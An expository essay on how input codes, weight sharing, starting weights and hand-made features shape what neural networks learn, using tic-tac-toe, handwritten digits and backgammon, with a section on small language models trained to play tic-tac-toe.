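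Adam and AdaGrad, two popular variants of gradient descent, adjust the step size separately for each weight. The step sizes then depend on the individual inputs, so rotating the inputs can change what the network learns, which it doesn't under plain gradient descent. Scrambling the order of the inputs still makes no difference. None of these methods gives a fully connected network a bias towards neighbouring squares.

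### How many squares a question needs at once

Insensitivity to scrambling would do little harm if the network could judge each square separately. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert introduced a measure of how far that is possible in *Perceptrons*, their 1969 book on simple networks. Their measure, the order of a yes-or-no question, is the smallest k for which the question can be answered by checking whether a weighted sum of features, each depending on at most k inputs, exceeds a threshold.

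Suppose each of nine inputs is 1 if x is on its square and 0 otherwise. The product of the three inputs on a line is then 1 if x fills the line and 0 if not, so x has won exactly when the products for the eight lines add up to more than one half. The question "has x won?" therefore has order at most 3, because each product depends on three squares.

The order is also more than 1. If comparing a weighted sum of the nine inputs with a threshold were enough to identify wins, the sums for the winning sets {1, 2, 3} and {7, 8, 9} would each exceed the threshold, and the sums for the non-winning sets {1, 2, 9} and {3, 7, 8} would not. But both pairs contain the same six squares, so their sums add up to the same total, which cannot be both more than twice the threshold and at most twice the threshold.

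If the designer supplies the eight products as inputs, the order drops to 1. This makes the rule easier to learn because fewer numbers are left to set. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations that a learner could label in every possible way. Li and colleagues restate a 1989 result that, for the least convenient mix of situations, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to it. For a weighted sum with a threshold, the VC dimension is normally the count of adjustable numbers:

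| What the learner adds up | Numbers to set |
|---|---|
| one count of completed lines | 2 |
| eight completed-line inputs | 9 |
| all products of up to three x-inputs, with weights tied by the grid's symmetries | 28 |
| all products of up to three x-inputs | 130 |
| the same products, with o-inputs as well | 835 |

Going from completed lines to products of up to three squares multiplies the worst-case number of examples by about 14. Adding the o-inputs, which are irrelevant to the question, multiplies it by another six.

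The rows with products correspond to networks that Giles and Maxwell built and tested in *Learning, invariance, and generalization in high-order neural networks* (1987). Each of their units receives products of inputs as well as the inputs. With one such product, a single unit learned exclusive-or in one pass through the four patterns, whereas Rumelhart and colleagues had reported a run that took 558 passes. Giles and Maxwell point out that the product was equivalent to a handcrafted hidden unit.

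They also tied weights by symmetry, which reduced 130 numbers to 28 in the table. In one test the unit had to tell a T from a C, each drawn in a three-by-three square on a ten-by-ten grid. Telling them apart requires products of three squares. They made all products with the same relative positions share a weight, and trained the unit on rotated letters in one arbitrary position. It learned the task in one to ten passes, and because the weights were shared, what it learned also applied to every other position.

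Minsky and Papert had considered products like these and thought them impractical because their number grows too quickly. A 19-by-19 Go board has 361 points and about 7.8 million ways to choose three of them. With hidden units, the designer doesn't have to list the products. A network with nine x-inputs and eight hidden units has only 89 weights and biases, and one setting of these makes each hidden unit detect a different line. But gradient descent still has to find the few products that matter.

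### Rules with and without a foothold

How hard that search is depends on more than the order. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, analysed it for inputs that are +1 or −1 with equal chance. Any function of such inputs is a sum of products, each with its own coefficient. Write a, b and c for three squares, with +1 for "x here" and −1 for "no x here". The function that is 1 when x fills all three and 0 otherwise is

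(1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + c)/8 = (1 + a + b + c + ab + ac + bc + abc)/8

The single terms a, b and c make each square informative on its own, since x is more likely to have the line if it has any one of the line's squares. Gradient descent can learn these terms first and then build the larger products from inputs the network already uses. The same is true of the full question "has x won?". An extra x can complete a line and never undoes one, so each of the nine squares has a single term with a positive coefficient.

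Exclusive-or lacks this foothold. In the same code it is the product ab (up to a sign), and neither a nor b alone gives any information about the output. Abbe and Boix-Adserà call the number of new inputs that a network has to take in at once the leap. The sum a + ab + abc has a leap of 1, ab + abc has a leap of 2, and abc alone has a leap of 3. They proved that if scrambling does not affect training, the number of steps needed grows at least as the square of the number of inputs for a leap of 2, and at least as the cube for a leap of 3. Doubling the number of inputs by adding irrelevant ones therefore quadruples the minimum number of steps for exclusive-or. A designer can reduce the leap to 1 by supplying ab as an input.

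Abbe and Boix-Adserà's most extreme example is a function that adds up all the inputs and takes the remainder after division by eight. They proved that no fully connected network with independent, symmetrically distributed starting weights can learn this function from noisy examples in a time that grows no faster than some power of the number of inputs. The proof assumes that a standard problem in cryptography is hard. A network that received the remainder as an input would have almost nothing to learn, much as Konen made Nimm-3 trivial by adding an input for "divisible by four".

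Starting weights can make just as large a difference. In several earlier experiments, fully connected networks with normally distributed starting weights failed to learn the product of all the inputs, which depends on whether an odd or even number of them are −1. But Abbe and Boix-Adserà found that a network with one hidden layer can learn it efficiently if each starting weight is +1, −1 or, with some fixed probability, 0. Both kinds of starting weight are random and neither favours any input, so an experimenter could easily assume that the choice between them doesn't matter.

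These results on training steps come with conditions. The theorem about leaps assumes gradient descent with random noise added at each step, which can itself slow learning. The proofs also require that scrambling leave the distribution of inputs unchanged, which Abbe and Boix-Adserà say is rarely true of real data. It isn't true of tic-tac-toe, because play stops at the first completed line. The lines therefore affect which boards occur, and a network might pick up clues from that. The five-step argument about scrambled boards, by contrast, holds for any set of boards.

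### Writing "off" as −1 instead of 0

In *Scaling and Generalization in Neural Networks* (1988), Subutai Ahmad and Gerald Tesauro tested a much smaller change of input code. They trained networks without hidden units on the majority function, which is 1 if more than half of the inputs are on. Its order is 1, so a weighted sum can compute it. They started from random weights, trained on random patterns, tested on other such patterns, and averaged most results over several runs.

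With 25 inputs, every additional 100 training patterns cut the failure rate by roughly 60 per cent. The number of patterns needed to keep the failure rate constant was proportional to the number of inputs.

They then wrote "off" as −1 instead of 0 and changed nothing else. The networks learned their training patterns faster and, for any given number of patterns, generalised about 5 to 10 per cent better. A network can compute the same functions with either code, because an input of 2a − 1 with weight w contributes 2wa − w, the same as an input of a with weight 2w and a change of −w in the bias. So the improvement must come from the path that gradient descent takes through the weights.

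Ahmad and Tesauro suggest that the cause is coding "off" as 0, because a mistake then changes only the weights of inputs that are on. Patterns whose answer is 1 have more inputs on, so mistakes on them change more weights, which biases training. With −1 for "off", every mistake changes every weight. They offer this as a plausible reason but didn't test it separately. Using −1 would still not help with square 9 in the earlier example. If the square is always empty, its inputs are always −1, and their weights change along with the biases, in the opposite direction.

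The choice of examples made a bigger difference than the code. Ahmad and Tesauro also trained networks only on "border" patterns, in which the number of inputs that are on is just above or just below half. Three border patterns per input, or 75 for 25 inputs, were always enough for the network to get the whole test set right. About 31 per cent of random patterns with 25 inputs are border patterns, so it would take about 240 random patterns to include 75 border ones. In tic-tac-toe, the boards with x on 4-5-6 and on 4-5-9 play a similar role. They rule out many wrong rules because they differ by the position of one piece and have opposite answers.

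### Reversing the learning process

Pavel, Gluck and Henkle trained their smallest network on eight patients, which left its answers for the other eight largely undetermined. Adding hidden units makes this worse, because the number of solutions rises quickly. Even the smallest network for deciding whether an odd number of three inputs are on, which has three hidden units, has 62 solutions.

Pavel and colleagues looked for a further constraint in how people had learned. For each person, they noted which patients had received the same diagnosis at least four times in a row, and whether it was right. The people who ended with the exclusive-or rule had settled on fewer wrong diagnoses along the way. Those who never learned the task had systematically applied wrong rules rather than guessing. The researchers concluded that where people start affects which rule they end up with.

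They devised a procedure called reversed learning to find matching starting weights for a network. They first trained a network to give one person's final answers to all sixteen patients. Then they continued training it on only the eight taught patients, using that person's early answers, including the mistakes, as targets. They used the resulting weights as the starting point for normal training on the eight correct diagnoses.

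These starting weights often led a network to the person's answers, but this shows little about how people settle on a rule. The procedure first trains the network on the same answers it later has to produce, and some trace of them presumably survives in the weights. As with meta-learned weights, the network already contained information about the right generalisation before the final training began.

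### Five networks for the same digits

In 1989 Yann LeCun, then at Bell Labs, compared networks with more and more structure built into the wiring. The task was to recognise handwritten digits in 16-by-16 images. The data came from 120 digits drawn with a computer mouse, twelve of each. LeCun placed every drawing in four neighbouring horizontal positions, which made 480 images, and chose 320 at random for training and 160 for testing. All five networks got every training image right:

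| Network | Wiring | Connections | Separate weights | Test images correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net-1 | no hidden units | 2,570 | 2,570 | 80.0% |
| Net-2 | 12 hidden units, fully connected | 3,214 | 3,214 | 87.0% |
| Net-3 | two hidden layers, each unit sees a small patch | 1,226 | 1,226 | 88.5% |
| Net-4 | as Net-3, with shared weights in the first hidden layer | 2,266 | 1,132 | 94.0% |
| Net-5 | shared weights in both hidden layers | 5,194 | 1,060 | 98.4% |

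The improvement from Net-2 to Net-3 is two or three test images, so local wiring alone did little here. Weight sharing did much more. In Net-4, the units in each of two 8-by-8 hidden groups apply the same nine weights to three-by-three patches all over the image. LeCun took the results as evidence that fewer free weights mean better generalisation. But Net-5 has only 14 per cent fewer free weights than Net-3, and its error rate is 1.6 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for Net-3. The choice of which weights to share seems to matter more than how many are left. The networks also differ in the number of hidden units, so the table doesn't completely isolate the effect of sharing.

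The data also favoured weight sharing. Because LeCun picked the training images at random from all 480, about 97 per cent of the test images had a shifted copy of the same drawing in the training set. This gives a large advantage to a network that treats a shifted digit like the original. The fully connected Net-2 had the same near-copies to learn from but still got 13 per cent of the images wrong. Shifting a digit by one pixel changes which inputs are on, and Net-2's wiring doesn't indicate that the new inputs are neighbours of the old ones.

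Local wiring was more useful in the simulations in *Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1988), which used the contiguity problem. In this problem, the answer depends on which active inputs are next to each other. Generalisation improved systematically as the experimenters restricted hidden units to smaller regions of the input, because the wiring supplied information about which inputs are neighbours, which a fully connected network lacks.

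The Bell Labs group had at first built in even more. Its 1988 digit reader used 18 hand-designed filters, and only the layers after them learned. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* trained every connection by backpropagation, but the network's wiring still constrained the weights heavily. The designers no longer chose the features and built in only the assumption that a useful feature is small and can appear anywhere in the image.

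## Learning tic-tac-toe from the raw board

In October 1990, members of a Usenet group on neural networks argued about whether a game-playing network needs hand-made features. Daniel Mahler proposed feeding a small network the outputs of feature detectors designed by experts. In *Re: A neural net who plays chess*, Hopkins (1990) replied by asking what would keep the hidden layer from producing such detectors itself.

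Hopkins suggested trying this on tic-tac-toe with a raw board, an input code that records only what is on each square. The network would have nine inputs, each set to +1 for the program's own piece, −1 for the opponent's and 0 for an empty square. About twelve hidden units would feed one output, the network's score for the position. The program would compute its training targets by looking one move ahead, using the true result where the game had ended and the network's own score everywhere else. Information about wins and losses would then spread backwards from the end of the game to earlier positions.

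Hopkins predicted that the program would open in the centre more and more often, that it would learn to answer a centre opening with a corner, and that some hidden units would become three-in-a-row detectors. The post gives no results. It is easy to show that such a network has room for line detectors, because a person can build one by hand, but it is much harder to find out whether training produces them.

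### Eight hidden units that recognise a win

Take Hopkins's inputs, with x as the program's piece, and use one hidden unit per line. Each hidden unit has a weight of 1 from the three squares of its line, a weight of 0 from the other six, and a threshold of 2.5. The unit for the top row then behaves like this:

| Squares 1, 2 and 3 | Sum | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| x, x, x | 3 | on |
| x, x, empty | 2 | off |
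| x, x, o | 1 | off |
| o, o, o | −3 | off |

The output unit has a weight of 1 from each hidden unit and a threshold of 0.5, so it turns on if x has filled at least one line. The last x sometimes fills two lines at once, and the output unit then receives 2, still above the threshold.

Backpropagation needs smooth units, but the same design works with logistic ones. If each hidden unit has weights of 10 and a bias of −25, a full line produces a sum of 5 and an activity of 0.993, while two x's and a blank produce a sum of −5 and an activity of 0.007. If the output unit has weights of 10 and a bias of −5, its activity is at least 0.99 when x has won and at most about 0.01 otherwise.

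The network has 72 weights from squares to hidden units, and 48 of them are zero. Training would have to find the 24 that matter and shrink the rest, or find a different solution, which is a real possibility. A larger network can split the detection of one line among several units, and the exclusive-or network of Rumelhart and colleagues learned to detect when neither input was on, where a person would have chosen to detect when both were on.

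### From recognising wins to choosing moves

A program can use this hand-built network to play. It tries each open square and moves there if the network then detects a win. If no square wins, it reverses the signs of the inputs, looks for a square where the opponent would win, and blocks it. If there is none, it plays at random. This program takes every immediate win and blocks any lone threat, but it doesn't guard against forks, where the opponent threatens to win on two squares at once.

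*Modular Neural Networks for Learning Context-Dependent Game Strategies* (Boyan, 1992) uses this same strategy, in a program called T-HAND, as an opponent for learning networks. T-HAND can lose only to a fork, so a network with a good record against it has probably learned something beyond line detection.

Boyan gave the network 18 inputs, two per square, and 20 hidden units, but no information about lines or symmetries. The network scored the position after each possible move and learned by temporal differences. In a match of 10,000 games, the best single network won 3,502, drew 5,976 and lost 522.

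A second version had eight such networks and used the one that matched the number of pieces on the board. It won 4,780 games, drew 5,175 and lost 45. Grouping positions by the number of pieces is a built-in abstraction, but this version also had eight times as many weights, so it is unclear from the comparison how much of the gain came from the grouping.

In *TD Learning of Game Evaluation Functions with Hierarchical Neural Architectures*, Wiering (1995) used the nine-input code that Hopkins suggested and an opponent with the same rules. The scores below are wins minus losses, divided by games played. Wiering calculated that a perfect player would score about 0.614, slightly above Boyan's estimate of 0.58.

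| Learner | Inputs | Hidden units | Training games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyan, single network | 18 | 20 | up to about 700,000 | 0.298 |
| Boyan, eight networks | 18 | 20 each | up to about 700,000 | 0.474 |
| Wiering, single network | 9 | 30 | 40,000 | 0.526 |
| Wiering, single network | 9 | 50 | 40,000 | 0.577 |
| Wiering, single network | 9 | 80 | 40,000 | 0.600 |
| Wiering, ten networks | 9 | 30 each | 40,000 | 0.598 |
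| Wiering, lookup table | none | none | 40,000 | 0.606 |

Wiering's scores average the best result from the regular tests in each of ten runs, which makes them a little too high. In the ten-network version, a fixed rule selected the network based on the square just played. This version played no better than a single network with 80 hidden units, though it trained in 51 minutes instead of 136. So here a large enough single network could play well without the designer's grouping.

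A setting called the sensitivity mattered more than size. Each of Wiering's hidden units multiplied its summed input by this number before squashing it, and a higher number makes the response steeper. The networks in the table started with a sensitivity of 3. With a starting value of 1, the network with 80 hidden units scored only 0.434, and the ten networks scored 0.507. Tripling the sensitivity has the same effect on a unit's output as tripling its weights and bias, so this is another case of starting values affecting what a network learns. Wiering's explanation is that moving one piece can turn a won position into a lost one, so the function the network has to learn has jumps, which steep units represent more easily.

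The steeper units may also be why Wiering's networks did so much better than Boyan's after far fewer games. But the projects also differed in input encoding, network size and variant of temporal-difference learning, so comparing them doesn't show whether nine inputs are better than eighteen.

The lookup table stored a separate number for each of about 4,560 positions, so nothing it learned about one position applied to any other. It still learned faster than the networks and had the highest average score. In 40,000 games, it received about 340,000 training examples, or roughly 75 per position. Tic-tac-toe has so few positions that a learner can visit nearly all of them. The scores therefore show that a network can learn to set up forks from the raw board, but not that it discovered the concept of lines or anything else that would carry over to new positions.

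David Fogel trained networks without gradients. Skycak (2022), in *Reimplementing Fogel's Tic-Tac-Toe Paper*, sets out Fogel's 1993 procedure as a programming exercise. The networks have nine inputs, between one and ten hidden units, and nine outputs, and they play on the open square with the highest output. Evolution starts from 50 networks with random weights. In each generation:

1. Every network produces a copy with small random changes to all its weights. Half the time, the program also tries to add or remove a hidden unit.
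2. Each of the 100 networks plays 32 games, always moving first, against an opponent that takes wins and blocks threats but makes a random move one time in ten. A win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10.
3. The program compares each network's total with those of ten others chosen at random, and keeps the 50 networks that come out ahead most often.

A run lasts 800 generations, or about 2.6 million games. The random changes reach every weight, including those from inputs that are always off, which backpropagation would not update. But the weights from those inputs have no effect on play, so selection can't favor good changes to them over bad ones, and they drift. Skycak writes that the final network should beat a random player the vast majority of the time. A player that could only complete and block lines would probably do so too.

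### The 958 finished boards

Researchers can test generalisation directly by holding back some of a set of positions with known answers. The usual set for tic-tac-toe is the UCI collection of 958 finished boards, each labelled by whether x has won. Matheus and Rendell used these boards in 1989, in research on programs that build new features from given ones.

*Random Intersection Chains* (2021) describes a later method of this kind. The method repeatedly picks boards at random and keeps only what they have in common, so that frequent combinations of squares survive. It then selects the combinations that best predict the winner. With suitable settings, it found all eight of x's lines and all but one of o's, without information about which squares are neighbours. When it kept too many frequent combinations, rare ones that happened to predict the winner displaced some of the real lines. A search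 through combinations of squares can therefore recover the lines, at least on a board this small.

Ordinary learning programs score well on these boards. In *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025), a plain neural network averaged 99 per cent accuracy. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 98 per cent, and a single decision tree 89 per cent. But the data contain a shortcut, so the network's high accuracy does not show that it had learned the lines.

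Since x moves first, x has one more piece than o whenever x makes the last move. If x wins, there is one extra x. If o wins, the numbers are equal. Only draws break the pattern, because a full board also has an extra x. Among the 958 boards are 626 wins for x, 316 wins for o and 16 draws, so several rules do well:

| Rule for "x has won" | Boards right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| x has a line | 958 | 100% |
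| there are more x's than o's | 942 | 98.3% |
| o has no line | 942 | 98.3% |
| always yes | 626 | 65.3% |

With Hopkins's inputs, a single unit with no hidden layer can apply the counting rule, using nine weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5. This unit does not detect lines, yet it classifies 98.3 per cent of the boards correctly. A score of 99 per cent is therefore weak evidence that a network has line detectors. Even 100 per cent is not conclusive, because counting correctly classifies every board that isn't full. Only the 78 full boards require more than counting, and the 16 draws among them are rotations and reflections of three boards.

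Such a substitute rule is visible in a decision tree. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) describes a tree with 20 rules that got 93 per cent of its test boards right. On a board where x held the top row, it answered that x had won. One sufficient reason for this answer was that o held none of squares 1, 3, 5 and 8. Every winning line passes through at least one of those squares, so o could not have won, and in this data set that nearly always means x did. But the tree also answers that x has won when x holds 1, 3, 4, 5 and 8 and o holds the rest, which is a draw.

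An experimenter could easily test for the shortcut by showing the trained network unfinished boards, such as a single x in the centre. The network should answer no if it uses the line rule and yes if it uses the counting rule. A wrong answer would show that it had not learned the line rule as a person understands it, though it might still have learned something about lines and failed to apply it to boards unlike any it had seen.

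### Looking for lines in a trained network

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, looked for combinations of inputs that affect a trained network's answer. Their tic-tac-toe networks had five fully connected layers, with 100 units in each hidden layer, and classified the finished boards with 100 per cent accuracy. The method masks some squares by replacing their values with the average over all boards, and records how the network's score changes. For the middle row, the effect of the combination is

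I(4,5,6) = v(4,5,6) − v(4,5) − v(4,6) − v(5,6) + v(4) + v(5) + v(6) − v(none)

where v is the score when the network sees only the listed squares. The subtractions remove whatever the squares contribute singly or in pairs. If a network's score were a plain weighted sum of the squares, the result would be zero. If the score were the number of lines x has filled, and masked squares counted as empty, it would be 1 for a filled line and 0 for every other combination.

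Li and Zhang divided x's wins into eight groups, one for each winning line, and plotted effects for two of them, the middle row and the right-hand column. The same combination of squares usually had a similar effect on different boards. Across all their data sets, about 20 to 80 combinations per example had an effect at least a twentieth as large as the largest. Nine squares allow 512 combinations, so the networks used a small share of them, though more than the eight winning lines. Separately trained networks also agreed on many of the strongest combinations.

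This suggests that the trained networks rely on recurring groups of squares. It doesn't confirm Hopkins's prediction about hidden units, because the method measures only effects on the output. A network could get the effect of the middle row from one hidden unit or from a hundred that each contribute a little. Counting pieces could also create interactions if the score levels off, because it would then no longer be a plain sum.

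Li and Zhang show elsewhere in the paper how a shortcut can keep a network from learning combinations. They coloured photographs so that birds were always blue and backgrounds always red, and networks trained on these images relied much less on combinations of image regions. The number of pieces on a finished tic-tac-toe board is a similar shortcut.

### Language models and the notation of the board

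When a language model learns tic-tac-toe, it starts from weights already trained on large amounts of text rather than from random ones, and it receives the board as text. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights each, to choose moves. The models wrote out answers, and training made the answers that earned a higher reward more likely. The rewards came from a program that had worked out perfect play for every legal position.

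Before training, the models chose a best move in at most 8 per cent of positions, even when the program forced them to answer in the right format. After training, they did so in 27 to 76 per cent, depending on the model and the version of the training. They learned to recognise finished games much sooner than they learned to play. At the first saved checkpoint, the largest model already recognised 97.8 per cent of finished positions, while its choice of moves improved gradually.

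The notation made a large difference. The best model chose a best move 73 per cent of the time when the prompt described the board in words, but 44 per cent when it showed the same board as a grid of characters. Replacing X and O with random characters did less harm, and combining the two changes often brought the models close to their original performance. The description in words groups the squares by row and labels each row, and Nagar and Tan found features inside the model that responded to labels such as "Row 1" and "empty". A person would probably find the grid clearest, because it shows the columns and diagonals.

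They also tested whether the models use the symmetries of the grid. In one version, they split the positions at random, so a test board could have rotated or reflected copies in the training set. In another, they kept all copies of a board on the same side of the split. The best model scored 74 per cent with the random split and 71 per cent with the stricter one, so it could handle boards whose copies it had never seen but gained little from seeing the copies. On symmetrical boards it chose matching moves only about 57 per cent of the time. Some of those mismatches may be harmless, because many positions have more than one best move.

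To see what the training had changed inside the largest model, Nagar and Tan trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property of the board from the model's internal activity. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Property | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stage of the game | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Pattern on a line | 0.861 | 0.856 |
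| Strategic situation, such as "must block" | 0.686 | 0.684 |

Training made the model far better at choosing moves, but line patterns and strategic situations were no easier to read from its activity than before. Nagar and Tan conclude that the training made the model rely more on information already explicit in the prompt and did not give it new abstractions. They also found that boards sharing a line pattern clustered together in the model's activity before it had any tic-tac-toe training. This clustering may come from the model's earlier training on text, or simply from the prompt listing the squares row by row.

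A probe shows only that information is present. To find out where the model uses it, the researchers took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves and copied the model's internal activity on one board into its run on the other. With copying at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without copying. Copying at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. All these measurements come from the end of the prompt, before the model writes out its reasoning, so they would miss anything it works out about lines while writing.

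These models are very small, so the results are weak evidence of what the largest ones do. Much larger models also had trouble with the game fairly recently. In one game shown in *Who is a Better Player* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash missed an immediate win against GPT-4o. Developers have since replaced both with far stronger models.

### Picking numbers that add up to 15

There is a more thorough way to change the notation. Two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, without repeating any, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Now write the numbers in a square:

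| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three different numbers from 1 to 9 does. Picking a number is the same as marking its square, so this game is tic-tac-toe without a board.

A fully connected network with random starting weights and one input per number for each player learns this game as well as it learns tic-tac-toe. The numbers are the squares in another order, and the order of the inputs doesn't affect how well such a network learns. A person who doesn't know about the magic square has to do arithmetic instead of looking for lines. A language model might have read about the magic square and translate the game into tic-tac-toe, or it might try to add up the numbers.

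The number game would separate knowledge of tic-tac-toe from knowledge of its usual appearance better than new symbols do, because it removes the rows and columns from the prompt. Neither Nagar and Tan nor *Skill Issue* (2026) tests it. Nagar and Tan changed the symbols and the layout but kept the grid. *Skill Issue* translates the instructions into other languages, but its Chinese version still shows the usual numbered grid.

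### The missing comparison

Boyan, Wiering, Fogel, and Li and Zhang all gave their networks only the squares. None of them also trained the same network with line detectors, so their results can't show what the detectors would have added.

Lopes, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer in *The Geometry of Logic*. They built a different abstraction into a transformer by dividing its internal numbers into values and types and letting only the types control what happens to the values. They trained it and a plain transformer on 11 data sets covering ten tasks, from ten basic examples each. The divided transformer did better on every data set, by an average of 26 percentage points. That gain came from a change inside the network, so it doesn't show what line detectors would add.

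A direct trial of line detectors could use Boyan's network with 18 inputs and 20 hidden units and train it in three versions:

- The plain version receives only the squares.
- The line version also receives eight inputs for each player, showing which lines that player has filled or could still fill, and with how many pieces.
- The control version receives the same kind of inputs for eight false lines, such as 1-2-6, 4-5-8, 3-7-9, 1-3-8, 2-4-7, 5-6-9, 1-4-9 and 3-4-6.

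The false lines overlap exactly as the real ones do, with square 4 taking the place of the centre, but none of them is a winning line. The control would show whether an improvement came from the right abstraction or just from having more inputs. Each version should learn from training sets of several sizes, since the lookup table showed that enough games can hide any difference. Test boards should include unfinished positions, so that a network can't succeed just by counting pieces. They should also include positions whose rotated and reflected copies are all missing from the training set.

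The experimenter should test recognising wins and choosing moves separately. Line inputs make recognising wins almost trivial, but choosing a move can take more than adding up lines, since no single setting of the 1986 network's shared weights could play both position A and position B correctly. The plain version would also test Hopkins's prediction. The experimenter could compare each hidden unit's activity with each of the eight lines, then remove the units that match a line and see whether the network stops recognising wins on that line but still recognises wins on the others.

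## Backgammon: one learning rule, several input codes

Backgammon research includes a comparison close to the one missing for tic-tac-toe. In 1987, Tesauro and Sejnowski used backpropagation to train similar networks with and without hand-made features, and measured how well each one played (*A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*).

Backgammon is a race in which White and Black each move fifteen men in opposite directions along 24 locations, called points, as the dice allow. The first to take all their men off the board wins. A man alone on a point is a blot. An opponent who lands on a blot hits it, and it has to start again from the far end. Two or more men on a point "make" it, so the opponent can't land there. There are about 10²⁰ possible positions, so the lookup table that did so well at tic-tac-toe can't be used here. Looking ahead also takes a lot of computation, because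 there are 21 different rolls and about 20 legal moves for each.

### Learning from an expert's scores

Another program listed the legal moves, so the network didn't have to learn the rules. The network scored each move, and the system played the highest-scoring one. The inputs described the dice and the position before and after the move.

Tesauro, a strong player, scored moves in 3,202 positions on a scale from −100 to +100. About 1,250 came from textbooks and 1,000 from games in which Tesauro played both sides. Earlier networks had handled another 800 badly, and Tesauro created the last 150 to correct particular mistakes.

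Most legal moves had no score, because no expert could comment on them all. If the researchers had left these moves out, some inputs would probably have stayed off throughout training, and their weights would not have been trained. So they showed the network a random quarter of the unscored moves (8 per cent for double rolls), each with a random score between −65 and +35. The average is below zero because a move that an expert passes over is more likely to be bad than good.

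They tested the networks on 1,000 other positions, counting how often the top-scoring move was Tesauro's choice. The networks also played whole games against Gammontool, a commercial program of intermediate strength from Sun Microsystems. Once a game became a pure race, with no more hitting or blocking possible, Gammontool's method chose the moves for both sides.

### One input for two ideas

The input code had a group of units for each point. Tesauro and Sejnowski first used ten units to describe the point before the move, five for each player, and six more to describe it after the move. These six were active only if the number of men had changed, and stood for no men, one, two or more, three, four, and five or more.

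After training, the network tended to pile men on the 20 point, a valuable point near the end of White's path. In one position White had to play a 5 and a 1. Most people would move two men from the 4 point, one to 9 and one to 5. The network also played 4 to 9, but used the 1 to move a man from 19 to 20. This was a bad move because it left White with fewer chances to make other points nearby.

The cause was the input for "two or more men after the move":

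1. In training, this input was on whenever White made the 20 point. Tesauro scored such moves highly, so backpropagation changed the weights to give a higher output when the input was on.
2. Adding a third man to the point turns on the same input, because the number has changed and is still at least two.
3. The network therefore gave piling moves credit for making a point that White already held. This credit could outweigh the penalty for a poor distribution of men.

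The new code had eight units for the result of a move instead of six, and some of them also showed whether the number of men had gone up or down:

| Men on the point | What a player calls it | Old inputs that come on | New inputs that come on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | making the point | two or more | making |
| 2 → 3 | piling | two or more, three | three |
| 3 → 2 | stripping | two or more | stripping |

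With the new code, the network chose the usual human move in the example and stopped piling men on certain points. Tesauro and Sejnowski write that its overall play improved significantly, but they give no figure.

The old code contained enough information to distinguish the two ideas, because the "before" units showed whether White already held the point. But those units are the same for every legal move in a position, so by themselves they raise or lower all the scores together and can't change which move scores highest. A hidden unit would have had to combine them with the "two or more" input, or the weight from the "three" input would have had to become negative enough to cancel the undeserved credit. Either solution needs enough examples in which piling gets a low score. Tesauro and Sejnowski's longer account of the work, *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (1989), warns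 that some codes produce false generalisations that only an excessive number of examples might correct.

### What the features were worth

The 459 inputs also included eight kinds of feature that a program computed from the board. Most were simple counts, such as the total distance White's men still had to travel (the pip count) or the number of points White held in the inner board (the last six points). The hardest to calculate was blot exposure, the chance that the opponent's next roll hits a blot. It depends on every enemy man that could reach the blot and on the points that block the way. Tesauro and Sejnowski guessed that the order of this feature, in Minsky and Papert's sense, might be 30 or more.

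One of Tesauro and Sejnowski's examples shows what the blot exposure feature did. Black has opened by moving a man to the 18 point, and White has to play a 3 and a 2. Without the feature, the network moved one man from 12 to 15 and another from 12 to 14. That is the right move in the starting position, which gives the network almost the same input, but here Black can hit one blot with a 3 and the other with a 4, and 20 of the 36 possible rolls contain a 3 or a 4. With the feature, the network moved one man from 12 to 14 and another from 17 to 20, so that Black needed a 4 to hit either blot, and only 11 rolls contain a 4. (Both counts leave out hits that use the sum of the dice.) Tesauro and Sejnowski hadn't thought of this move and judged it the best by far.

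They then compared networks with different parts missing. The layers column gives the number of units from input to output:

| Network | Layers | Agreed with the expert | Won against Gammontool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network | 459-24-24-1 | 54.0% | 59% ± 3 |
| One hidden layer | 459-24-1 | 54.2% | 57% ± 5 |
| One hidden layer, half the training positions | 459-24-1 | 51.8% | 58% ± 5 |
| Half as many hidden units | 459-12-1 | 53.8% | 54% ± 5 |
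| Gammontool's features instead of the usual ones | 410-24-12-1 | 49.3% | 54% ± 3 |
| No hidden units | 459-1 | 48.5% | 50% ± 3 |
| No training noise | 459-24-12-1 | 49.9% | 45% ± 3 |
| No features | 393-24-12-1 | 48.8% | 41% ± 2 |

Removing the features reduced performance the most, but the network without them was also smaller than the best one, with 66 fewer inputs and half as many units in its second hidden layer. No network in the table combines the usual features, the noise and the 24-12 layout, so the difference of 18 percentage points between 59 and 41 does not isolate the effect of the features.

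Network size probably accounts for little of the gap. Halving the single hidden layer lowered the win rate by about three percentage points, which is within the margin of error. A better comparison is between the featureless network and the one with Gammontool's features, which had the same hidden layers and differed by only 17 inputs. The featureless network won 41 per cent of its games, and the one with features won 54 per cent. So the features raised the win rate by roughly 13 percentage points, even though they weren't the ones Tesauro and Sejnowski had chosen.

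The network with Gammontool's features also beat Gammontool by a small margin. It received the raw board too, and it learned from Tesauro's scores how to weigh the features. The features alone therefore did not determine how well a program played.

The "noise" was the random treatment of unscored moves. Never showing the network these moves lowered performance by 10 to 15 percentage points. Removing only the randomness from their scores lowered it by 7 or 8, so some of the benefit presumably came from the wider variety of moves.

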